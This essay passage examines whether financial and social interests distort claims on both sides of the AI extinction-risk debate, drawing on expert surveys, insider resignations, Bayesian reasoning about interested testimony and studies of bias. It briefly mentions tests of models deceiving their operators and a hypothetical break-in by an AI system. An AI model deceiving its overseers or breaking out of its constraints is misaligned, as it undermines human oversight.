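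More recent data suggest that the pattern has continued. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor's product in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those where it shared the cost. The comparison includes no trials without industry funding, so the true effect of sponsorship could be larger. Publishing the full protocol, the advance plan for how a trial will run, made no clear difference.

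*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) found a much larger effect in 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). Authors with industry ties were therefore about seven times as likely to reach this conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that they were 88 times more likely, but 88 is a ratio of odds. The odds were 29 to 2 for authors with industry ties and 10 to 65 for the others, a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjusting for factors such as article quality.

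People who run a drug trial have to count the patients who got better, while someone reviewing the research on passive smoking can choose which studies to discuss and how much weight to give each. Very few of the passive-smoking reviews followed a systematic method, and three quarters didn't disclose who had paid for them. Tobacco companies could also look for reviewers who already doubted the danger, so Barnes and Bero's figures don't show how many people changed their minds for money.

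If AI resembles medicine, interests should have a modest effect on tests of whether a model deceives its operators and a much larger effect on overall judgments about whether humanity will survive. But the comparison is loose, because most research on AI models is closer to basic science than to clinical trials, and *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out that researchers know much less about how industry money affects basic science. Nobody seems to have repeated Lundh's study for AI by comparing many tests of the same models according to who paid for them. The nearest substitute is to compare the opinions of people with different employers.

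### Is the alarm a corporate plot?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) answers people who think AI companies talk about extinction for profit. Some say the talk advertises the product, because an AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of office work. Others say it distracts the public from plagiarism and water use, or prepares the way for laws that would leave AI to a few well-connected companies. Alexander replies that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.

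His main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey in which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, questioned 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

The group's 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents allows a direct check on the effect of employers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median probability given to extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5% in both industry and academia. The researchers had promised respondents anonymity, so nobody could advertise an employer's product by exaggerating the risk.

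This is good evidence against the simplest version of the plot, because if company jobs made people more alarmed, the industry median should have been higher. But the test is coarse. People like to answer in round numbers, which can hide a moderate difference between two medians. Some employees may feel pressure to sound alarmed and others to sound calm, and these effects could cancel out. And "industry" includes every firm whose staff publish AI research, while the suspicion concerns the few that build the most advanced systems.

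People inside those few companies may be much gloomier. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces part of the thread in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. If that is right, Alexander is wrong to say that company insiders are no more worried than outsiders. But it would not support the plot theory, because Coxon added that many executives understate their fears to the press.

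Alexander's "over half" also depends on how the question is worded. In 2023, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across four wordings. Grace and colleagues also found that 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Of 671 respondents asked how much people's concerns about AI came from misunderstanding the research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

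The argument about timing is stronger. Alexander links to a 62-page record of a discussion about AI risk between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and Amodei didn't work in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and that he hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. He was still asking for coordination in 2026. His shares in Anthropic can't have caused a fear he had eight years before the company began.

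But that early record isn't evidence about the conclusions Amodei reached later, because someone can sincerely fear AI for years and still be biased about who should be in charge of it. At some point he decided that the right response to a dangerous technology was to start a company that builds it. His fortune now depends on that decision, so a suspicious reader should examine that belief most closely.

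### Who answers, and who joins

The survey counts each person once, which avoids one problem with judging a field by its publications. Suppose that 20 out of 100 researchers fear a catastrophe, and that each of the 100 writes one paper a year on the subject. If a donor then pays ten of the worried researchers to write five papers a year each, the worried group's output rises from 20 papers to 60, while the other researchers still write 80. The worried group's share of the literature goes from 20% to 43% without anyone changing their mind. A donor who funds only people who are already convinced can therefore distort what outsiders read, even if every grantee is honest.

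A survey counts only the people who reply, and in 2023 that was 15% of those AI Impacts contacted. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human intentions, estimated how much this could matter in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, a survey could find that 40% are worried when the true share is about 20%. For example, if 18 of 100 researchers are worried, and 30% of them reply but only 10% of the other 82 do, there are about five worried replies and eight others, so roughly 40% of the replies come from worried researchers.

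AI Impacts tried to prevent self-selection by paying respondents $50 and mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in its invitation. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader points out that people who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, by their own account, gave the same 5% median as everyone else. That is a good reply to the charge that committed believers produced the median. But it creates another problem, because the people least likely to have an ideological stake in the answer have also thought least about the question.

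Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea, and correctly pointed out the survey's links with effective altruism. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research, and the acknowledgements thank Jaan Tallinn and Scott Siskind, who writes as Scott Alexander. AI Impacts answers that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please anybody. Donors probably could not have made thousands of strangers write "5%", but they could more easily influence which questions researchers got to answer.

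The wording of a survey question may affect estimates of AI risk more than funding does. Grace and colleagues cite an earlier study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but some may have written 5% when they meant only that the danger was small but not absurd.

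People's views seem to differ much more with the groups they choose to join than with who employs them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a discussion of the subject at Harvard gave a median answer of about 50% beforehand. The 2023 survey report also mentions a 2022 study of superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, most of whom have no career in AI.

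| Group | Median estimate | What they estimated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI experts in the same 2022 study | 3% | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers in industry, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers in academia, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Grace and colleagues |
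| AI researchers who had thought a lot about it, 2023 | 9% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Grace and colleagues |
| Audience at the Harvard event | About 50% | Much the same, if AI development continues unimpeded | *Views on AI Existential Risk* |

Differences in dates and wording explain part of this spread. AI improved a great deal between 2022 and the Harvard event, and extinction alone is less likely than extinction or disempowerment. But people who already fear AI are also more likely to spend an evening hearing about it or to choose it as a career. Grace and colleagues admit that they can't tell whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. The superforecasters didn't take part because they feared AI, though they also knew less about it than the experts did.

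Anyone who joins a community of people worried about AI acquires interests that aren't financial. Their friends would be disappointed if they changed their minds, and they may have a reputation for having seen the danger early. Amodei's 2013 discussion shows that he wasn't protecting a company, but he was already talking to people who took the danger seriously. Alexander's evidence doesn't rule out this kind of influence, which probably matters more than money for most people who work on AI safety.

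Interests of any kind do not easily explain why AI researchers' opinions have shifted. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. But AI researchers had as much to lose from a slowdown in 2026 as in 2023, and probably more. Either the evidence changed or worry became more respectable, and a survey can't show which.

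### The same tests for the other camps

Alexander asks whether disinterested people share a belief, and whether its holders believed it before they could gain from it. The other camps should have to answer the same questions.

Many AI researchers share the ethics camp's worries. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, 71% of those asked about worsening inequality said it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 86% of those asked about false information said the same. Most of these researchers have no connection with the foundations that fund AI ethics, so nobody can reasonably attribute concern about present harms to foundation money. But the survey does not support those in the ethics camp who consider the risk of catastrophe negligible, since a majority of respondents put it at 5% or more.

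As with Amodei, the timing rules out one motive for Timnit Gebru but leaves others. She was hostile to effective altruism and to OpenAI years before she had an institute to fund, but she already worked in a field that competes with AI safety for attention.

Optimists can use the survey too. The 68% of researchers who expected more good than harm from AI included many academics. People in industry gave a slightly higher probability to an extremely good outcome, with a median of 12.75% against 10% in academia. If working for a company has any effect here, it makes people more hopeful. But hope doesn't imply that the danger is tiny, and nearly half of those who expected more good than bad still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome such as extinction. Marc Andreessen's much greater confidence needs other support. He has spent most of his career investing in technology, so he has no earlier,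 disinterested views to compare with his current ones.

Skeptics are harder to assess as a group because their claims differ. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worked for Meta while it was spending heavily on language models, and he said then that they would not lead to human-level intelligence. That opinion was inconvenient for his employer, so it deserves some extra credit. His view that AI won't wipe anyone out was convenient for Meta, and is just as convenient for the $3 billion AI company he now runs. Alexander makes a little fun of this by mentioning LeCun's company and his lack of worry in the same sentence, which is fair only if he would also find the same joke funny about Amodei.

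### Speaking at a cost

People who lose something by speaking are harder to suspect of speaking for gain. Alexander lists several such people. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI, putting the chance that it would destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away, but he didn't know that when he refused. Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars when he left Anthropic, two months before it listed its shares.

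The sacrifices vary a good deal. Hinton was 75 and near the end of his career, while Coxon was 27. Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but this was true of Hinton only after he resigned. Some of those who left also gained something. Coxon reached an enormous audience, and Christiano had a nonprofit whose work matters more if the danger is real. Christiano sacrificed nothing obvious when he said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

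People who issue a warning and keep their jobs may give up even less. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. It did not ask for an actual slowdown, and a rule that slowed every company equally could benefit those already ahead. But many of the signatories own shares that would lose value if governments ever did slow the research. It is hard to tell whether their interests favored signing overall.

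Gebru is the clearest case in the ethics camp, since she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. That is good reason to think she believed what the paper said, but it adds no weight to her doubts about extinction, because she gave up nothing by expressing them. Similarly, Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement shows that he valued being free to criticise the company, but it only indirectly supports his 80% estimate that AI will kill everyone.

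Optimists who made a comparable sacrifice are hard to name. An investor who says that AI is safe usually stands to gain if people agree. Coxon's counterpart would be a safety researcher who came to think the danger was small, said so, and lost a grant. Such people may exist, but their stories are less dramatic than a resignation over fears of the end of the world, and some probably just find another job. The shortage of famous examples is therefore weak evidence that the safety camp's insiders all remain convinced.

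Making a sacrifice for a belief is evidence of sincerity, but people have made great sacrifices for false beliefs. How strongly a sacrifice supports the claim that the danger is real depends on how much more often somebody would make it if the danger were real than if it weren't.

### What an interested warning is worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. When somebody gives a warning, the reader multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing the warning if the system is dangerous, divided by the probability of hearing it if the system is safe.

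Somebody with no stake might warn about 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones. Their warning is 4 times as likely when a system is dangerous, so it raises the probability of danger from 20% to 50%. Somebody who gains from alarm might warn about 90% of dangerous systems and 75% of safe ones. Their warning is only 1.2 times as likely when a system is dangerous, so it raises the probability from 20% to about 23%.

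| What the reader hears | Chance of hearing it if the system is dangerous | Chance of hearing it if it is safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested warning | 80% | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| A warning from someone who gains from alarm | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| That warning, followed by a denial from someone who gains from calm | 75% | 90% | 0.83 | 20% |
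| A warning from someone who loses by giving it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

The person in the bottom row usually keeps quiet even when the system is dangerous, because speaking up is expensive. Their warning is still the most informative, since they would hardly ever give it about a safe system. If they also stood to become famous, they might warn of danger in 15% of safe systems. The ratio would then fall from 6 to 2, and the chance of danger would be about 33%. Much of the argument over Coxon is about how far the audience made up for the lost money.

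The denial in the table comes from someone who is as biased as the person who gains from alarm, but in the opposite direction. The denial's ratio is 0.75 divided by 0.9, which exactly cancels the 1.2 and returns the reader's estimate to 20%. The same cancellation happens when Sacks discredits the safety camp by pointing to its donors and Johnston discredits the backlash by pointing to its investors, if both are right and the two biases are equally strong. The reader then learns nothing from either camp's claims and has to rely on the other evidence.

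Discounting interested testimony does not show that AI is safe. Suppose the reader had also studied a break-in by an AI system and judged it three times as likely if the system was dangerous as if it was not. That evidence would raise the odds of danger from 1 to 4 (20%) to 3 to 4 (about 43%). If an interested warning and an interested denial then cancelled out, the probability would stay at 43%. A skeptic who has shown that nobody's testimony can be trusted still has to account for the break-in. If the other evidence were reassuring, the reader would likewise remain reassured after discounting the testimony.

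Multiplying the ratios this way assumes that the statements are independent, meaning that once we know whether the system is dangerous, hearing one statement doesn't make another more likely. Three independent warnings from people who lost by giving them would raise the odds of danger from 1:4 to 216:4, or about 98%. But Zeteo reports that Coxon's thread prompted others at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI to speak. If they would have joined in whether or not the danger was real, their statements are not further evidence, and the reader should stay at 60%. If some of them had seen evidence that Coxon hadn't, their statements do count for more, and it is worth finding out what they saw.

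The strength of a warning as evidence also depends on how many people could have given one. If 20 insiders decide independently whether to speak, each with the 30% and 5% chances in the bottom row, at least one warning is almost certain if their systems are dangerous, but there is still a 64% chance of one if all the systems are safe. Learning only that somebody resigned in protest therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about 1.6, which raises its probability from 20% to 28%, so one resignation from a large company is weaker evidence than it seems. A reader who could count the colleagues who saw the same things and said nothing would also have to consider their silence, but it is only weak evidence of safety because many of them would lose money by speaking.

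## Whether people debunk both sides evenly

Someone who discounts a warning because the speaker gains from alarm should discount a reassurance just as much when the speaker gains equally from calm. The four sets of experiments described here, run by psychologists and political scientists, help show whether people do this. None concerned AI, so applying them to its critics and defenders takes some guesswork.

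### Bias in oneself and in others

In 2002 Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students how much they showed eight well-known biases, such as taking credit for success but not for failure, and how much the average American did. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. They might have thought that Stanford students reason better than most people, so the researchers asked 30 students in the next year's class to compare themselves with their classmates. These students gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap that was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. A survey of 76 travellers at San Francisco airport gave a similar result.

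People admitted to procrastinating and dreading public speaking at least as much as their classmates, so they did not claim to be better at everything. Pronin and colleagues explain that people notice when they procrastinate but not when their interests bias their judgment, because then they feel they are just looking at the facts. An investor who asks himself why he thinks AI is safe will therefore remember arguments, not his shares, and a safety researcher will likewise remember test results instead of her grant, though each can easily see what the other has to gain.

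In another experiment, 20 pairs of strangers took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one randomly chosen person in each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 of the pairs, the person with the high score thought the test more valid than their partner did. These 30 people then rated how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the influence on their partners at 4.30 on average and the influence on themselves at 3.57.

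Most of that gap came from the high scorers, who rated their partners' bias at 5.00 and their own at 3.67. The low scorers rated their own bias (3.40) almost as high as their partners' (3.60). If this small result holds more widely, people are quicker to see sour grapes in losers than complacency in winners. They would then be more suspicious of Gebru's complaint that others took her field's funding than of the contentment of those who received it.

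Everyone in this experiment judged a partner with the opposite score, so it can't show whether people excuse only themselves or anyone who agrees with them. The difference matters for AI because people often defend a whole camp. There are hints that people excuse their allies too. The students in the first survey also rated their own parents as less biased than the average American. Pronin and colleagues also mention early findings from Northern Ireland, where people on each side of the conflict thought their opponents were more biased than their own side.

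Someone with this blind spot, who sees bias in everyone else but not in himself, may be mistaken only about himself. That is a reason to read Weiss-Blatt on safety donors and Tyler Johnston on investors, but to look elsewhere for tough scrutiny of either writer's allies.

### Overestimating self-interest

In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner published evidence that people exaggerate how much self-interest drives others. In one of their studies, according to the psychology newsletter Experimental History, 63% of students said they would give blood for nothing and 73% said they would for $15. They guessed that 32% of their peers would give blood for nothing and 62% for $15. So payment raised the share who said they would give blood by 10 percentage points, but the students expected it to raise the share among their peers by 30.

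The original sample was small, but Lyu, Ho and colleagues (*Self-interest Is Overestimated*, 2021) repeated two of the studies with 800 Americans and 799 Britons, after registering their plans. People again overestimated how much payment affects willingness to give blood, by a little over half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary), and how much being a smoker affects someone's views on smoking policy, by about 0.8 of a standard deviation.

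The students only said whether they would give blood, and Experimental History notes that only about 3% of people actually do. They may therefore have judged themselves too generously rather than their peers too cynically. They may also have hidden from themselves how much $15 would tempt them. The smoking study is harder to explain this way, because people have less reason to flatter themselves about a policy preference.

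Even when people are biased, self-interest may be the wrong explanation. Ylikoski (2022), in *Understanding the norm of self-interest*, describes a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, who asked people such as spouses and teammates how responsible they were for joint results. People expected their partners to claim a larger share of the credit for good results than of the blame for bad ones, but their partners claimed too large a share of both, probably because they remembered their own actions best. Similarly, a safety researcher may overrate the tests she ran herself, and an investor may overrate the products he has watched succeed, even if neither is trying to protect an income.

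Ylikoski also reports Miller's view that people suspect anyone who claims an unselfish motive but readily believe someone who admits to a selfish one, since he has no reason to lie about it. If Miller is right, listeners will search harder for a hidden motive behind Moskovitz's grants than behind Nvidia's lobbying, even if they favor neither side.

These studies can't show that interests hardly affect what people say about AI. The participants had $15 or a smoking habit at stake, not a fortune, and sponsors do shift conclusions in medicine. Still, the studies give people a reason to lower their first guess about the effect of money, whether on a donor's grantee or an investor.

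### A conflict of interest against a flaw in the evidence

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) measured how much an alleged conflict of interest lowers belief in a claim. They showed 439 American students, and later 199 other American adults, scientific claims that were either invented or unfamiliar. Six claims appeared alone, and six others each came with a different kind of criticism.

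In one example, a Dr Martinez says a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. Some participants read that his study had no control group, while others read that he had been a paid consultant to the powder's maker for more than eight years. Everyone rated the claim on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared each rating with the average for the same claim without criticism.

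| Criticism | Change among students | Change among other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study has a flaw, such as no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| The scientist has a conflict of interest | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this research | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| The scientist fabricated data in earlier research | −0.79 | −0.93 |
| Other researchers think the scientist sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |
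| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |

The differences among the top four rows were not statistically significant, and the bottom two criticisms had no clear effect. So saying who paid the scientist lowered belief about as much as showing that his study was badly designed. A critic of AI safety, or of the industry, may be able to lower belief in a report just by saying who paid for it, which takes much less work than finding a mistake.

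The participants may have been reasonable. They had no other information about foot powder, and a consultant's fee is a fair reason for caution when nobody can check the work. Whether they lowered their belief by the right amount depends on how often paid consultants get things wrong, which the experiment didn't measure. Scientists may respond differently. Barnes and colleagues cite a study that found the quality of a researcher's methods mattered much more to credibility than the source of funding. They suggest this may be because the study's participants were scientists.

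This experiment shows how powerful an accusation of vested interest can be, but not whether people use it fairly, because the participants weren't already for or against foot powder. Most research on trust in AI doesn't show whether people use it fairly either. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a survey that asked separately about trust in the AI industry, in government and in AI technology. Trust in the technology had a correlation of 0.67 with trust in the industry and 0.39 with trust in government, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some people may distrust AI because they distrust the companies, but others may distrust the companies because they fear what those companies are building.

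To find out whether a speaker's employer changes how people take a warning, researchers have to vary the employer and keep the warning the same. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* uses a suitable design, in which someone disagrees with a scientist's claim and the researchers vary whether that person is an expert and whether they have a conflict of interest. For AI, researchers could show people the same warning attributed to an Anthropic employee, a Coefficient Giving grantee, a venture capitalist or a professor with no outside money, and then do the same with a reassurance. If safety supporters excused the grantee's conflict of interest and optimists excused an equal one in the investor, that would be direct evidence of uneven debunking.

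### How listeners take "what about you?"

Chow and Levin (2024, International Organization) tested how Americans respond when a foreign government answers criticism by pointing to America's own record. In one scenario, Russia, Turkey or Germany secretly gives $60 million to a candidate in a French election, and the American government condemns this and promises to punish it. The other scenario is about the mistreatment of refugees. The 2,452 participants then read that the accused government had made no comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards.

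When the reply cited similar American misdeeds, approval of the American criticism fell by 18 percentage points and support for sanctions by 10, compared with no comment. When those misdeeds were decades old, approval fell by 13 points and support for sanctions by 9. An unrelated charge, about torture at Guantánamo Bay, lowered approval by only 7 points and had no clear effect on support for sanctions.

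The reply had about the same effect whether it came from an ally or an adversary. Approval fell by 22 points when Germany made it and by 21 when Russia did. The fall was smaller for Turkey, perhaps because participants already had opinions about its treatment of Syrian refugees. Americans were more even-handed than we would expect from the blind spot, since they accepted a point against their own government from Russia, a country many of them dislike. They also gave more weight to closer comparisons, as they should when judging a tu quoque.

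But participants also read that independent fact-checkers had confirmed the counter-charge. People following the AI dispute rarely get such confirmation, and they can dismiss an unwelcome list of donors by doubting the person who compiled it. The experiment measured whether people approved of the criticism and wanted sanctions, not whether they believed that Russia had paid the candidate.

A second experiment, with 3,200 participants, tested replies from the American government. None of them helped in the election scenario. In the refugee scenario, a reply saying that the government had investigated the complaints and made improvements reduced the damage by 11 points, and one citing its wider record of helping refugees reduced it by 8. Similarly, a safety group with money from Anthropic shareholders might do better to explain what it has done about the conflict of interest than to call the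 question a distraction.

### A biased accuser can still be right

Even if people debunk selectively, their arguments can still be good. If a tax inspector audits only members of the opposing party and finds that one of them hid income, the bank records prove it just as well as if he had audited his own party too. Likewise, if Sacks could show that a donor suppressed reassuring test results, his silence about investors would not excuse the donor.

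Selective debunking, or ontological gerrymandering, can mislead people who compare the two sides, even when every statement is true. Suppose money has distorted 10 out of 100 safety reports and 10 out of 100 industry reports. A critic who examines only the safety reports can find ten real cases and describe each accurately. Readers who never hear about the other ten will conclude that safety money corrupts research and industry money doesn't.

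A selective critic may also accept weaker evidence against opponents than against friends, which matters most where readers can't check that evidence themselves.

Fairness matters for other reasons when the critic has power. *Whataboutism in International Law* (2024) argues that the relevance of a "what about" reply depends on whether the accuser owes the accused fairness, a duty that generally comes with public power. By that reasoning, a newsletter writer may investigate whichever donors she likes, but Sacks, as a presidential adviser, owed safety groups and AI companies the same scrutiny because he could help turn his suspicions into policy.

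An even-handed critic judges both sides by the same standard, but one side may do much worse by it. Barnes and Bero applied one test to every review of passive smoking, and found that authors with tobacco ties were far more likely than others to call it harmless. Anyone who had insisted on equal suspicion of both groups would have been wrong.

### Checks for even use

Telling people about a bias doesn't do much to correct it, so a writer who only reminds himself to be fair will probably conclude that he already is. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 Stanford students to compare themselves with other students on qualities such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people do this, and were asked how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, 24% said they had rated themselves too favourably,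 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% said they had been too modest. *The Bias Blind Spot Across Childhood* calls the blind spot "quite difficult to overcome" in adults.

Comparing the two cases directly may work better than judging each separately. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025), in *People Are More Skeptical of Others’ Public Virtue Motivations than Their Own*, studied the motives people see behind public good deeds, such as conspicuous generosity or online activism. People were more suspicious of others' motives than of their own when they judged them separately, but not when they compared them directly. But direct comparison doesn't always help, since the airport travellers compared themselves with other travellers and still claimed to be less biased.

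A critic can also state the principle before naming a target. For example, he might commit to discounting any forecast by someone who would lose more than a year's income if it were wrong, and only then list the people this covers. The list would probably include many venture capitalists, but also safety researchers whose jobs depend on public concern. If he then wants to exempt somebody, he has to change the rule openly. He could still choose a rule by guessing whom it will cover, so it is safer to let someone from another camp help write it.

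Another check is to imagine the same funding coming from the other side. A safety researcher who sees no problem with safety donors paying for reporters through the Tarbell Center can imagine Andreessen Horowitz paying for the same reporters, with the same guarantee of editorial independence. If she would distrust their articles, she needs a reason to trust Tarbell's, such as a better record of leaving reporters alone. An optimist who complains about Tarbell should ask himself whether he would also complain if Andreessen Horowitz funded the reporters.

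This check relies on imagination, and people may imagine their friends behaving well. A stricter check would remove the names from a description of the funding, ask people from several camps how much they would discount the work, and then reveal the names. None of the four sets of experiments did this or tested whether stating the principle first makes people fairer.

Writers can also check their own record. Someone who has written about 20 safety reports and 20 industry reports can count how often he named the funder. If he did so for 18 of the safety reports and 4 of the industry reports, he has probably been using two standards, even if he felt fair while writing. He might have a good explanation, such as that most of the industry reports had the company's name on the cover. If not, he should look up who paid for the other 16 industry reports.
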